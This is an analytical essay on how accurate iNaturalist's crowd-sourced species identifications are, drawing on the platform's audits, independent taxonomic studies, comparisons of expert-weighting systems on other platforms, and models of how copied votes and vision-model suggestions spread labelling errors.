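But the top of the range is probably too high. iNaturalist said after v0.5 that the roughly 450 uncertain Research Grade observations "simply weren't matched to a validator" and that many were almost certainly correct. Under its scoring rules, labels can be uncertain for other reasons too. Of the 14 uncertain Research Grade labels in v0.1, only three lacked a reply from a qualified person. For seven, a validator could confirm only a coarser name, and for the other four, validators contradicted each other. A lack of reviewers may well explain a larger share of the uncertain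 labels in v0.5, but some of the 450 observations probably have photographs that don't show enough to identify the species.

Leaving out the uncertain labels gives 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 76), or about 98.5% correct. That estimate is fair only if the uncertain labels are correct as often as the others, but they probably belong to harder cases.

The number of uncertain labels also depends on how cautious the validators are. Before v0.1, iNaturalist suggested that validators give the finest name they were 99.99% sure was right. In the results, it described the rule of thumb as about 99%, which allows a hundred times as much risk of error. A validator looking at a worn painted lady butterfly could easily confirm the species at 99% but stop at the genus at 99.99%.

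### Mallards and monarchs

A random observation is not a random species. In v0.1 the typical (median) observation was of a taxon with 16,140 observations on the platform, and only 132 of the 1,000 were of taxa with fewer than 1,000. iNaturalist says itself that common, easy species such as mallards and monarch butterflies have an outsized effect on the result. The average is

accuracy = Σ (share of observations that are of species s) × (accuracy for species s)

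so a species with a million photographs counts ten thousand times as much as one with a hundred.

One user, traianbertau, looked up the 20 African Research Grade observations in v0.1. They included 12 animal species, nine of which traianbertau considered unmistakable. One of the other three, a lizard, may have been misidentified. loarie replied that African observations made up the same share of v0.1 as of the platform, which is true but doesn't show how reliable the labels are for African lizards.

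By December 2025, validators had assessed more than 18,600 Research Grade observations over the five rounds, finally enough for a rough estimate of accuracy for rare insects in North America. The estimate was 76% (95% confidence interval 64% to 85%), based on 74 observations. In iNaturalist's earlier analyses, "rare" meant fewer than 100 observations of the taxon.

Suppose labels are 96% correct for common species and 76% correct for rare ones. If one observation in fifty is of a rare species, the average is 95.6%, so the rare species barely lower it. If someone builds a test set with half its observations from each group, the average falls to 86%.

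The 76% figure again counts uncertain labels against the consensus, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the names are wrong. After v0.1, loarie suspected that rarer taxa do worse mainly because validators are more often unsure about them. This is still a problem for test builders, who need a label they can defend when a system disagrees with it. For that purpose, a label nobody could confirm is not much better than a wrong one.

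Common species can be difficult too. In v0.3 the estimate for common European fungi was 81%, with an interval of 68% to 91%. That width implies a sample of only about fifty photographs, but even the upper end of the interval is below the platform's average. Estimates from smaller samples are very imprecise. The estimate for all Research Grade fungi was 83% after v0.1, based on six observations, and rose to 95% when v0.2 was added, based on 19. The first two rounds together had only five observations of rare African insects, and the interval ran from 15% to 95%.

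Wrong names are also common where a species isn't expected to occur. iNaturalist's geomodel estimates where each taxon is likely to be found. Staff sent the 223 dragonfly observations that looked most out of place, about one in ten thousand, to the dragonfly expert Dennis Paulson, and 197 of them (88%) were misidentified. The other 26 included real discoveries, such as a slaty skimmer in Colorado, outside its known range. In a similar check of hoverflies, 267 of the 365 most unusual observations (73%) had the wrong name. So even when a collection is about 95% correct overall, most of the records that would change a distribution map can be wrong.

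### Ants, termites and sedges

Independent studies of single groups give a better idea of when a photograph is enough. *From citizen to scientist* compares the community's names for ants in 300 observations from the Balearic Islands with expert identifications. The names were right 99% of the time at family level, 90.91% at genus level and 69.91% at species level. (The species figure must come from fewer observations, presumably those that had a species name, because no whole number out of 300 gives 69.91%.) Labels were more accurate when experienced users had taken part. Poor photographs made surprisingly little difference, because people could still recognise the common species. Scoring a system on genus instead of species could cut the label error for these ants from about 30% to 9%.

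For termites, a consensus may add very little. For *Evaluating the data quality of iNaturalist termite records* (Hochmair, Scheffrahn and colleagues, 2020), Rudolf Scheffrahn, who built up the University of Florida's termite collection, reviewed 2,201 records from the Americas. He judged only the genus and higher groups, since telling termite species apart often takes a microscope. Among the 1,792 records with a genus or species name, those with Research Grade status were no more accurate than those without it. The Americas had only about 400 Research Grade termite records, so the test could have missed a small advantage. But there is little reason to expect a second person's agreement to help if neither person can see the relevant feature in the photograph.

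The most favourable comparison is a study of plants, *Quantifying error in occurrence data* (White, Soltis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers expected iNaturalist to do worse than herbaria, the collections of dried plants that botanists have traditionally relied on. They chose ten plant families in the south-eastern United States, ranging from families whose observations mostly reach Research Grade to families where fewer than a third do. From each, they took 500 Research Grade observations and 500 images of herbarium specimens, then checked the names against a standard regional flora.

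| Verdict | iNaturalist | Herbarium images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.3% | 76.3% |
| Unsure | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Outdated name | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Incorrect | 1.3% | 3.3% |

The herbaria were at a disadvantage because a specimen usually has one image, while an iNaturalist observation often has several. Checking the extra photographs resolved 113 observations that were uncertain at first. The botanists who originally named the specimens had the plant itself, so the uncertain herbarium images don't show that those botanists were guessing. Still, the result counts against the idea that crowd labels are much less accurate than professional ones.

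iNaturalist's plants also had about the same share of incorrect labels in this study as Research Grade observations had in iNaturalist's own audits, 1.3% against 1% to 2%. The unsure share was far higher, at 14% against 3% to 8%. Sedges accounted for much of it. Before scoring, a group of botanists had agreed to mark a plant as unsure if the picture showed no flowers or fruit and the identification key for its family didn't use leaves. iNaturalist's validators have no such rule. It seems that the two groups agree fairly well on which names are wrong and less well on how much a photograph has to show before a name counts as right.

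Location can supply some of the evidence a photo lacks. The crab identifier loarie is confident about identifying the smooth-handed ghost crab in eastern Australia, where it has two lookalikes, but not in Southeast Asia, where it has about six. The same photo can therefore support a species name in Australia but only a genus in Southeast Asia. A system given the photo without the location, as GPT-5.2 was, has a harder task than the people who made the label.

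### Validators who could see the answer

Several users objected to v0.1 because the validators could see the existing names. If a photograph is already labeled "painted lady", a tired validator may just agree. loarie replied that a blind test would be needed to measure the validators' skill, but that iNaturalist only wanted to measure the observations. iNaturalist argued that seeing earlier names would not affect the estimate as long as the validators were qualified.

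Other users supported this. One pointed out that nobody expects museum taxonomists to cover the old labels before examining a specimen. Tony Rebelo, who identifies South African proteas, had written in 2019 that an existing name prompts an expert to check for the known pitfalls. That is believable for someone who knows the pitfalls, but less so for a validator who has named the species only three times.

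iNaturalist also wrote that mistakes by validators could push the estimate down as easily as up. I don't think that holds when the names are visible.

 

When a validator accepts a wrong name, the error is counted as a correct label. The opposite mistake, rejecting a right name, is less likely when the right name is on the screen. The estimate is therefore probably somewhat too high, but these rounds don't show by how much.

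Validators contradicted each other on only 1.6% of observations in v0.1 and 1.2% in v0.2, but this doesn't prove that the consensus labels were right, because validators could see each other's answers. During v0.2, for example, Rebelo told another participant that the name they had just agreed with was out of date. Identification normally works this way on the platform, and it probably improves the answers, but it means that four validators don't provide four independent checks.

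traianbertau proposed a direct test, in which one group would identify a sample of difficult species without seeing names or vision suggestions and another group would identify the same sample with both. The 2017 experiment is no substitute. It hid the observers' notes along with the names, and it counted a coarser answer as an error where the later audits would usually count it as uncertain. One of its participants, a spider specialist, suggested hiding only the other people's names, which would have avoided most of the trouble.

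### Three identifications on the same platform

The rule for choosing validators is also partly circular. People qualify because the community agreed with them, and their answers are then used to check whether the community is right. loarie acknowledged that somebody could call a thousand unknown insects "honey bee", be right three times by luck and qualify. Identifications of one's own observations count too. The user arman_ had to validate a plant genus after identifying it only in three of their own photographs, using names from the vision model.

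Some evidence suggests that a person's record on the platform predicts their accuracy. For each observation in the 2017 data, iNaturalist added up the identifiers' past "wins" (improving identifications of that taxon) and "fails" (identifications that the community rejected). According to the fitted model, a name was 99% likely to be right if its identifiers had a combined 200 wins and no fails, and 62% likely if they had ten of each. But the rule for validators counts only wins, so someone with ten wins and ten fails qualifies as easily as someone with ten wins and no fails.

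Another user, wildskyflower, noticed a problem with matching validators to the species on the label. Suppose a few overconfident people keep identifying a difficult beetle as species A, when most specialists would stop at the genus. Most of the people with improving identifications of species A will then be those same overconfident people, and the specialists who would object may never qualify as validators because they don't use the name. This would hide errors in the groups where a wrong consensus is most likely.

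In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a forum thread about the 2026 round, a user from Tasmania described a milder version. The island has only a few species in several genera, so local identifiers can easily name them and look like experts in the whole genus. iNaturalist then sends them photographs from mainland Australia, where those genera have many more species, and they can only confirm the genus.

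iNaturalist's answer is that unfamiliar species lead people to give coarse names, which makes a label uncertain and doesn't make it falsely correct. This is right for validators who follow the instructions, as the Tasmanians did. On the wider distrust, iNaturalist replied that some of it probably came from discomfort with semi-anonymous people whose reputation rests on the platform and not on outside credentials, and asked for better ways to vet validators at that scale. Stricter rules also have a cost, since fewer people qualify and more observations go without a review.

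The plant study gives iNaturalist some support here, because botanists who did not qualify through the platform rejected just as few labels. But they too could see the existing names, because the scoring software displayed each image's file name, which contained the species.

### Are newer labels getting worse?

In *Accuracy Experiment*, another forum thread about v0.6, a user noted that the shares of incorrect and uncertain labels seemed to rise steadily with the year of the observation. The trend was clearest when the sample included observations that still needed identification. Users suggested causes including more beginners, more difficult species and more records from regions with few experts.

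The simplest explanation is that people have had more time to correct older observations. An observation from 2018 has had eight years to be corrected, while the average one from 2026 was about three weeks old, because the sample included only about five weeks of that year. Results looked excellent for 2015 and terrible for 2016, but those years had only 24 and 45 observations. As one participant noted, results were nearly flat between 2017 and 2024.

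A single audit can't fully separate the two effects, because

age of the observation = date of the audit − date of the observation

and the date of the audit is the same for the whole sample. Every newer observation is also a less-reviewed one. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence of a real decline, and most of it is probably an effect of age and small samples. To find out, iNaturalist could compare observations of the same age in different rounds, such as those that were a year old in May 2024 with those that were a year old in early 2026. Rounds v0.4 and v0.6 already contain both groups. Until someone makes that comparison, a test builder who needs very recent photographs, perhaps to avoid ones that a model has trained on, should expect their labels to have had less checking than the published averages imply.

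## When should an expert overrule the crowd?

An expert who finds a wrong name on iNaturalist has one vote, the same as everybody else. In the forum thread *Implement an iSpot style reputation system*, a professional entomologist explained that correcting a misidentified flesh fly only moves its label up to the family or the order. The entomologist then has to find other users who know flesh flies and ask them to vote for the right name. The same person counted four or five people on the platform who bother to identify Indo-Pacific corals. Overturning two wrong votes takes five right ones, which for a coral would mean all of them.

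### What experts can do on five platforms

Other platforms give experts more power, though they differ on how much and on who hands it out.

| Platform | Who chooses the experts | What an expert can do | How others can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Nobody | Cast one vote | Cast more votes |
| iSpot | The iSpot team at first, then other users by agreeing | Cast a heavier vote | Back a rival name with more weight |
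| eBird | The project, which recruits regional reviewers | Keep an unusual record out of the public data | Send the reviewer more evidence |
| iRecord | The platform, with national recording schemes | Accept, reject or rename a record | Reply to the verifier |
| Observation.org | The platform | Approve or reject a record | Reply to the validator |

eBird, the bird-recording platform of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, saves its experts for surprises. Automatic filters flag a species, date or count that is unusual for the region. A volunteer reviewer who knows the local birds then looks at the record and may ask the observer for a photograph or a description. If the reviewer doesn't accept the record, it stays on the observer's own list but drops out of the public maps. Most records of common birds never reach a reviewer.

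Britain's iRecord relies on named verifiers, who can also mark a record as impossible to verify from the evidence. Many iNaturalist records reach these verifiers. *Best Practice for Using iNaturalist in the UK*, a guide on iNaturalist's forum, describes how records pass from iNaturalist to iRecord and then to county recorders and national schemes. It advises observers to show their real names, because recorders come to recognise them and trust their records sooner. The transfer leaves out notes on habitat, so a verifier who doesn't open the original record may overrule the crowd on less evidence than the crowd had.

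Observation.org has volunteer validators for different groups of species, and image-recognition software approves many of the easy records. On all three platforms, users usually appeal by writing back with more evidence, often to the person who made the decision.

iSpot, which started in Britain in 2009, has no final judge, but its votes are far from equal. Silvertown, Harvey and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the identification of organisms*, explain the rule. Every user has a separate reputation in each of eight groups, such as birds, plants and invertebrates. The weight behind a name is the sum of the reputations of the person who proposed it and everyone who agreed. If the heaviest name passes a threshold, it becomes the "Likely ID".

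The iSpot team gave a few recognised specialists a high reputation at the start. Other users earn theirs when people agree with names they proposed. They gain a full point when one expert agrees, or when several users whose reputations add up to at least one agree. Agreeing with somebody else earns nothing, so users have no reason to click "agree" on everything. Fake accounts are little help because they start at zero.

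iSpot's eight groups suit a platform that also covers animals better than Pl@ntNet's single weight for all plants, but they are still broad. A beetle specialist's vote on a starfish counts as much as their vote on a beetle. Reputation can only go up, so mistakes never reduce an expert's weight.

In January 2010, designated experts helped with 60% of iSpot's names. Four years later they helped with about 40%, yet the share of observations that got a name had not fallen. Silvertown and colleagues take this as evidence that users had learned to do the experts' work. These figures show that the system could keep naming observations with less expert help, but they don't show whether the names stayed as accurate.

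As an outside check, the team sent 46,736 British records of plants and moths to iRecord. Experts there reviewed 3,287 of them and confirmed 94% of the plant records and 92% of the moth records. These rates are good but no higher than iNaturalist's for Research Grade labels, where every vote counts equally. The two checks covered different organisms and followed different rules, so comparing them can't settle whether weighting votes helps.

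Silvertown and colleagues also looked at 14,611 observations with two competing names. They report that the reputation system improved accuracy in 57% of these cases, but they counted how often the winning name differed from the losing one at the same taxonomic level, such as one species against another. They had no independent answer to check against, so they assumed the winning name was right.

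### Fifty-two experts in Western Australia

The best record of what experts contribute comes from a campaign that gave them no special powers. In February and March 2024, Thomas Mesaglio, a PhD student, recruited 52 volunteers who knew the plants of Western Australia to spend three weeks identifying iNaturalist records from three national parks. They included herbarium curators and professional botanists, but also amateurs, because someone with years in the field can often recognise a plant without its flowers.

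Mesaglio's forum post *The value of expert identification blitzes* describes adding identifications to almost 11,000 records. More than 7,000 of these already had a species name, and 92% of those names were right. Among the roughly 3,500 records with Research Grade status, 97% of the names were right. Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia*, a summary of the published study, reports that 83% of the wrong names were in the right genus.

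Corrections were a small part of the work. If 8% of 7,000 names were wrong, the experts corrected about 560. They also narrowed more than 2,400 vague names to species and brought more than 5,000 observations up to Research Grade. The experts mostly contributed agreement and detail, which an ordinary vote can supply. The campaign succeeded because it got enough experts to look at the same records within a few weeks, which solves the coral problem without changing the rules.

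Mesaglio counted an expert's identification as correct unless a second expert corrected it. The experts skipped many of the hard plants, including wattles, which have many similar species and had few active specialists on the platform. The 92% therefore applies to plants that somebody felt able to judge. Mesaglio advises future campaigns to recruit specialists for the neglected groups first.

Such campaigns have few people to draw on. In January 2022, 92% of iNaturalist's 2.5 million users only uploaded observations, and most of the users who identified observations were not specialists.

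### The reputation score iNaturalist didn't adopt

The idea of giving some iNaturalist users more weight is almost as old as the voting rule. In the 2014 thread *community identifications*, Mikael Behrens praised the rule for its faith in the community and proposed that the platform certify experts for a taxon and a region. An expert in the dragonflies of Texas, for example, would have a heavier vote on dragonflies there.

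In 2017 Scott Loarie, then iNaturalist's co-director, explored a version without certificates that used the "wins" and "fails" the platform had already recorded for each person and taxon. He called the Research Grade threshold "pretty naive" and suggested on iNaturalist's blog that a score based on this record could replace it. The score could also help send observations to the people most likely to identify them.

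The model's results support extra votes less strongly than they seem to. A name from someone with a long run of wins had a 99% chance of being right, but a name from someone with no record already had a 96% chance. Only fails changed the chance much, and they probably reflect the organism as much as the person. Anyone who works on a confusing group of flies will collect both wins and fails, because other users keep disagreeing about those flies. The score may be more useful for finding labels that need another look than for finding people who deserve more votes.

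Loarie objected that the idea might turn identification into a game, and that users might not understand why one observation had become Research Grade and another had not. A commenter added that someone whose identifications the community keeps rejecting may be careless, or may be the one expert correcting a common mistake. Similarly, a user can collect wins by always proposing the best-known name in a group where people often misuse it. The score would then give more weight to the people who spread the error.

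iNaturalist never put the score into its voting rule. The 2019 forum discussion of an iSpot-style system ended with a moderator's statement that any future reputation would depend on what people did on iNaturalist and not on outside credentials. But part of the idea survives in the accuracy audits, which choose their validators by counting improving identifications.

### How good are the experts?

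Letting experts overrule the crowd makes sense only if they are right more often than the crowd. Few studies have tested whether they are, and the results vary a great deal with the task.

*Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016) compared seven experts from a bumblebee conservation organisation with 40 people who knew little or nothing about bumblebees. The experts could name about 21 species on average, while most of the others could name none. Everyone saw 20 pairs of bumblebee pictures three times and judged whether each pair showed the same species. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the experts were right 56% of the time, no better than the others.

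That result is weaker evidence against experts than it sounds, because the task was unusual. The pictures were paintings from two field guides, so participants had to see past the differences between two artists. They couldn't zoom in, use a key, or consider the place and date, and they never had to name a bee. The experts answered "don't know" on 11% of trials, against less than 5% for the others, and were more likely to give the same answer when a pair was repeated. When they did commit to an answer, they were right about 63% of the time. With only seven experts, these results are tentative, but caution is useful in a labeller, and a score that counts only correct answers gives no credit for it.

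The same group's next test was much closer to real work. Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018), in *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, gave 80 photographs of newts to 17 people with a British licence to survey great crested newts. They had to sort the pictures into species and name them. They averaged 83%, with individual scores from 44% to 94%. All rated their own skills as good or very good. Neither this rating nor their years of experience reliably predicted their scores, although 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link with experience.

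Applicants for the licence need a reference from someone who already has one, but they don't have to pass an identification test. The person with 44% and the people with 94% therefore had the same credential. The group agreed with the label on 96% of the great crested newt pictures but only 69% of those of the palmate newt, a smaller species that is easy to confuse with the smooth newt. Some of the disagreements may not have been the surveyors' mistakes, because the researchers took the labels from the websites where they found the photographs.

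Plankton specialists have similar trouble. In *Do experts make mistakes?* (2003), Phil Culverhouse and colleagues studied how people identify dinoflagellates, single-celled plankton that can cause harmful blooms. According to Austen and colleagues' summary, the experts were right 72% of the time overall, and between 38% and 95% depending on the species. Those who had learned the organisms in the field were 97% consistent when shown the same material again, compared with 75% for those who had learned from books. But they repeated their wrong answers as consistently as their right ones, so asking one expert twice is a poor way to find that expert's mistakes.

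Agreement between two experts can also look better than it was. In the mailing-list thread *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd* (2017), Loarie looked up 3,598 observations that two experienced identifiers had both named and found only two disagreements. One of them replied that there had been more than ten, but the others were missing from the count because he had corrected his own names after seeing that he was wrong. Even so, a rate of about one disagreement in 300 suggests that good identifiers working on animals they know do far better than the bumblebee test implies.

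The pair also discussed why an expert on a taxonomic group may be bad at identifying its members from photographs. One of them told a story about botanists who were so used to herbarium specimens that they couldn't find their own plants in the wild, and recognised them only after drying and flattening them. A taxonomist who works with insects in alcohol may have a similar problem, because alcohol fades the colours that appear in photographs.

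### When the expert and the label differ but nobody is wrong

An expert may reject a species label without knowing the right species, because the photograph doesn't show enough to tell. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* gives the example of the Veronicellidae, a family of slugs. Nearly all of the species can be told apart only by dissection, because the differences are in the reproductive organs. If the crowd has named a species from a photograph and an expert says that nobody could, the correct label is the family or the genus.

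However, a coarse answer may reflect the limits of the expert's knowledge rather than of the photograph. When an expert means "I can only ID this to genus", in iNaturalist's words, someone else may still know the species. iRecord avoids this confusion with a category for records that nobody can verify.

A name may also be wrong because the classification has changed since a user gave it. In the Western Australian campaign, 28.9% of the names in the shrub genus *Geleznowia* were wrong, far above the average. Until 2020 botanists recognised only one species in the genus, so anyone who got the genus right also got the species right. They now recognise seven. Many users who gave these plants the old name were probably right at the time.

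Counting outdated or incomplete names as errors makes experts look worse than they are. In *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections* (2015), Zoë Goodwin and colleagues examined 4,500 specimens of African gingers from 40 herbaria. They found that at least 58% had the wrong name before a recent revision of the group, and estimated that more than half of all tropical plant specimens are wrongly named. But they counted outdated names as wrong, along with names that gave only the genus or family. Their work on dipterocarps, a family of Asian rainforest trees, is a better measure of real disagreement. Collectors often divide one plant among several herbaria, and 29% of the divided specimens the team compared had different names in different herbaria. Some of those differences may only mean that one herbarium was slower to update its labels.

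*The research behind a taxonomic monograph*, which deals with morning glories, distinguishes later synonyms from misapplied names, and a test builder needs to do the same. A later synonym is easy to replace with the accepted name, but a name misapplied to a similar species is a real error, and finding it means looking at the specimen again.

iNaturalist handles changes of name separately from votes. Its curators, whom staff or the administrators of national sites appoint, maintain the list of accepted names. According to iNaturalist's *Curator Guide*, they can't remove or override anybody's identification. But when a curator replaces one species name with another, iNaturalist adds new identifications under the new name for everyone who used the old one, unless they have opted out. A single curator can therefore change thousands of labels in a way that no expert identifier can. Curators don't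 need to be experts in the group. To apply, they need an account at least 60 days old, 100 improving identifications and five flags that draw attention to problems.

Splitting a species is harder. iNaturalist uses an observation's location to choose between the new species where their ranges don't overlap. Otherwise it assigns the smallest group that contains them all, and people have to vote again. The old name can stay in use with a narrower meaning. Ornithologists once used *Rhipidura fuliginosa* for a group of fantails that they have since divided in two, and one half kept the name. A label from before the split and an answer from after it can therefore use the same name for different birds.

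### Rare knowledge and its opponents

People who want experts to have more power argue mainly from cases like the flesh flies and the corals, where the people who know the answer are too few to win a vote. More votes from everyone else may not help, because amateurs tend to make the same mistakes. On iSpot, users mistook the green-veined white butterfly for the small white about ten times as often as the reverse, although both were about equally common in the records. Silvertown and colleagues think many users didn't know the green-veined white existed.

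Being outvoted also drives experts away, and the crowd then loses their teaching as well as their votes. In *Why not empower recognised experts?*, a user objected to a system in which a specialist with decades of research has to argue with anyone who has downloaded the app. Under the proposal, one expert's identification would make an observation Research Grade, while it would take three from newcomers. In a later thread, *Should There Be More Reward Mechanisms for Identifiers?*, a user who had learned cicadas by studying an expert's identifications reported that the expert had left for reasons like these.

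Opponents ask who would decide which people are experts. Requiring a museum job would exclude many of the best amateurs, and vetting people one by one would take staff time that iNaturalist doesn't have. The newt licences support this objection, since they relied on a colleague's recommendation and went to people with very different abilities. But they aren't evidence against testing people. A platform could show a candidate 50 photographs of newts whose species is already known, and grant authority over newts to those who do well. This would be harder for obscure flies, because somebody has to supply the identified photographs, and that person may be the only candidate.

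Other objections concern non-experts. iNaturalist's stated purpose is to connect people with nature, and several users wrote that they would identify less, or leave, if their votes counted for less. One wrote elsewhere in the reputation thread that knowing every vote counts equally had made them more careful. WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* reports that nearly 2,500 of the platform's most active identifiers answered a survey in December 2025, and the reason they chose most often for identifying was to learn and become a better naturalist. That can support either side, since people who want to learn may welcome a firm correction or may learn more from having to defend an answer. iSpot, which weighted votes, attracted tens of thousands of beginners, so weighting by itself doesn't seem to put everyone off.

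Users may also agree with experts out of deference. Tony Rebelo, a protea specialist, wrote on iNaturalist's forum that users in southern Africa have a culture of agreeing with "our" experts because of their reputation. Another expert suspected that people agreed with him quickly because of what his profile said. When he later changed his mind, their votes for his mistaken identification remained, and he had to argue against it. Some users conclude that experts' votes don't need extra weight because their followers already add it.

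Informal deference to experts is a poor substitute for an open rule that lets them decide. If one expert names a fly and three people agree because they trust the expert, the record shows four votes even though only the expert identified the fly. Anyone who later uses the label will think it has much more support than it does. If the platform let the expert decide alone, it could at least record that one person had decided. Deference would still be a danger under that rule, because people who copy an expert's identification are unlikely to challenge it.

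The most serious worry is that one person's mistake becomes final. The experts in Western Australia corrected some of their own old herbarium names after seeing photographs of the living plants, so even a specialist with the specimen in hand can get it wrong. Austen and colleagues recommend that more than one expert verify each record. If each of three experts is wrong 3% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on about one record in 37,000. Specialists who learned from the same field guide will all be wrong together more often. Many groups have no second expert. For those, the best protection is to keep the evidence and the rejected names so that someone can review the identification later.

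### How many votes should outweigh one expert?

Both sides are right about some cases, and a little arithmetic shows which. Suppose that a photograph shows one of two species, which are equally likely before anyone votes. An expert names one, and k other people name the other. On photographs like this one, the expert is right with probability e and each of the others with probability q. If they all judge independently, then

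odds that the expert is right = [e ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]^k

If the others are each right 70% of the time, an expert who is right 90% of the time should outvote two of them but be outvoted by three. An expert who is right 99% of the time should outvote five but be outvoted by six. Equal votes make sense if the expert and the others are about equally accurate, as they may well be for mallards. A rule that lets one expert outvote any number of people treats the expert as always right.

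On species that most people get wrong, q is below 50%, so each additional vote for the popular name is evidence against it. No majority, however large, should then beat an expert who does better than chance. Supporters of override are right in these cases, as with the flesh fly. They are also right when k only looks large because many people copied the first vote, since copied votes add almost no evidence.

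The expert's accuracy has to be measured on the same kind of photograph as the one being labelled. The licensed surveyors averaged 96% on great crested newts, which would justify letting one of them outvote three people who are each right 70% of the time. But they averaged 69% on palmate newts, no better than one of those people, so even expertise in newts is too broad a category. The formula also doesn't account for photographs that don't show enough to identify the species. These should be left without a species name, whatever the expert or the majority says.

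A platform that doesn't know e and q very well could let experts remove a name without letting them replace it. An orchid identifier suggested something like this in *Why not empower recognised experts?* after finding many wrong names on marsh orchids. Under iNaturalist's rule, a species name with three votes survives one objection because it still scores 3 ÷ 4. The identifier proposed letting a recognised expert's single vote take such an observation back to genus. If the expert is wrong, the label loses some detail until other people restore it, which is less harmful than a wrong rename, because the next person to look is less likely to question a false species name that has an expert's authority behind it.

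## How do errors spread from one label to the next?

During iNaturalist's third accuracy audit, in March 2024, a validator called reiner received a photograph of a bracket fungus. Its only identification was a species name that an inexperienced user had accepted from the suggestions the app's image-recognition model shows before the user answers. In a comment under iNaturalist's announcement of the audit, reiner wrote that the fungus could be identified only to order from the photograph, and guessed that the user had picked the first suggestion. If one more person had clicked "Agree", the species name could have become Research Grade, then entered a scientific database and the training data of the model that suggested it.

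### From one suggestion to the next

Location data can prevent some of the model's mistakes before anyone sees them. iNaturalist found that combining the vision model with its geomodel raised accuracy by as much as 20% in some groups. But if the true species isn't one the model can suggest, every species it suggests will be wrong, which is a particular problem for fungi. In the forum thread *Log computer vision taxon guesses*, a mycologist explains that genetic work keeps revealing regional species that look alike, and that most of them have no name yet.

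The user is the next check, but it is hard to count how often users follow the model. iNaturalist puts a small icon on identifications selected from the suggestions. According to iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?*, the icon doesn't show whether the person relied on the model or already knew the name and wanted to avoid typing it. Two participants in the 2024 audit said they use the suggestions as a typing shortcut. The icon also misses users who follow the model by reading its suggestion and then typing the same name.

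A second identifier may catch the mistake, but an "agree" looks the same whether they studied the picture or only glanced at the name. A user in the 2026 forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* writes that many identifiers confirm familiar species from the bulk-review page without opening the full observation. This is plausible but only one person's impression.

Once the observation is Research Grade, a single objection can still remove a name that has only two votes. But fewer people are looking by then, because the observation has left the queue for identification. In the audits, validators who could see the existing names rejected 1% to 2% of Research Grade labels, which is the best estimate of how many errors get this far.

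Each week iNaturalist exports Research Grade observations with suitable licences to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database that researchers use to map where species live. Nobody identifies the photographs again during the transfer. If the community corrects a name afterwards, a later export updates it in GBIF, but researchers who have already downloaded the data still have the old name.

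The vision model also trains on a copy of the data. For version 2.11, iNaturalist exported the data on 31 December 2023 and released the model on 21 February 2024 (loarie, 2024, *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*). A correction made after the export was too late for that version, so the model could go on suggesting the wrong name until the next one.

A wrong label does more damage when the species has few photographs. iNaturalist trains on at most 1,000 photographs per taxon and draws a new selection each month. The western honey bee has more than 400,000 observations, so a mislabelled photograph has at most about a 1 in 400 chance of being selected, and it would then be one of 1,000. When a species has just reached the minimum of about 100 photographs, iNaturalist trains on all of them, so each mislabelled one makes up about 1% of that species' training photographs.

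Corrections spread the same way. iNaturalist's 2017 post *Vision suggestion updates* says that if someone chooses a wrong suggestion, "that turns into new training data". This works if somebody notices the mistake, but a wrong name that nobody notices also becomes training data, as an example of the wrong species. In the forum thread *Add a flag for frequent computer vision identification errors*, users asked for a special flag for mistakes that the model keeps making. Staff decided against it and recommended getting people to re-identify the affected observations, which would help retrain later models.

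### What copying does to agreement

Two matching votes are strong evidence only if the second person would have noticed the first person's mistake. Suppose that each of two identifiers is wrong 10% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong name half the time. If they judge independently, then

both right = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

both wrong with the same name = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%

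They agree on 81.5% of photographs, and 0.5 ÷ 81.5, or about 0.6%, of the agreed labels are wrong.

Now suppose that the second identifier copies the first 30% of the time and judges independently otherwise. A copied answer is wrong whenever the first one was:

agreed and right = 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 81% = 83.7%

agreed and wrong = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 3.35%

About 3.8% of the agreed labels are now wrong, more than six times as many as before, although neither person has become worse at identifying anything.

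| How often the second person copies | Photographs with an agreed label | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82% | 0.6% |
| 10% of the time | 83% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 87% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 91% | 5.8% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

Copying also makes agreement more common. A platform that judged its identifiers by how often they agree would think that they were improving.

An audit can't easily show how much copying there is. If 1.5% of agreed labels turn out to be wrong, the identifiers may err 10% of the time and copy 8% of the time, or they may err 15% of the time and never copy. To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure how often identifiers err when they can't see each other's answers.

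A vision model's suggestions can have a similar effect even if neither person sees the other's vote. Suppose that two people each independently accept the model's first suggestion 30% of the time, and that the model is also wrong 10% of the time. Because both sometimes accept the same wrong suggestion, the share of agreed labels that are wrong rises from 0.6% to 1.6%. In a difficult group where the model is wrong 30% of the time, it rises to 4.7%. These are correlated errors, which several judges make together more often than they would by chance, and here their shared source is the model's suggestions.

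### Do vision suggestions make people less accurate?

A suggestion can also prevent a mistake, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether suggestions do more harm than good. An experiment on identifying bumblebees found that suggestions can help even when the model is poor. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, trained a model on photographs of 22 British species that members of the public had sent in and experts had checked. Its first answer was right for only 51.9% of the test images, and one of its first three was right for 69.5%.

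The researchers compared two versions of an identification website. In the control version, people selected features they could see, such as the order of the stripes, and the site greyed out species without those features. The other version also displayed the model's three most probable species, with tips for telling them apart. If a user selected a feature that ruled one out, the next most probable species took its place. People could still choose any species.

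Both the people and the model became significantly more accurate when they worked together this way while remaining free to reach different answers. A statistical model that combined their final answers did better than either the people or the AI. So a model that is wrong nearly half the time doesn't necessarily make people less accurate. But the website required users to look at the bee and gave them reasons to reject a suggestion. On iNaturalist, a user can accept a name with one tap, and the model chooses among more than 100,000 taxa instead of 22 species.

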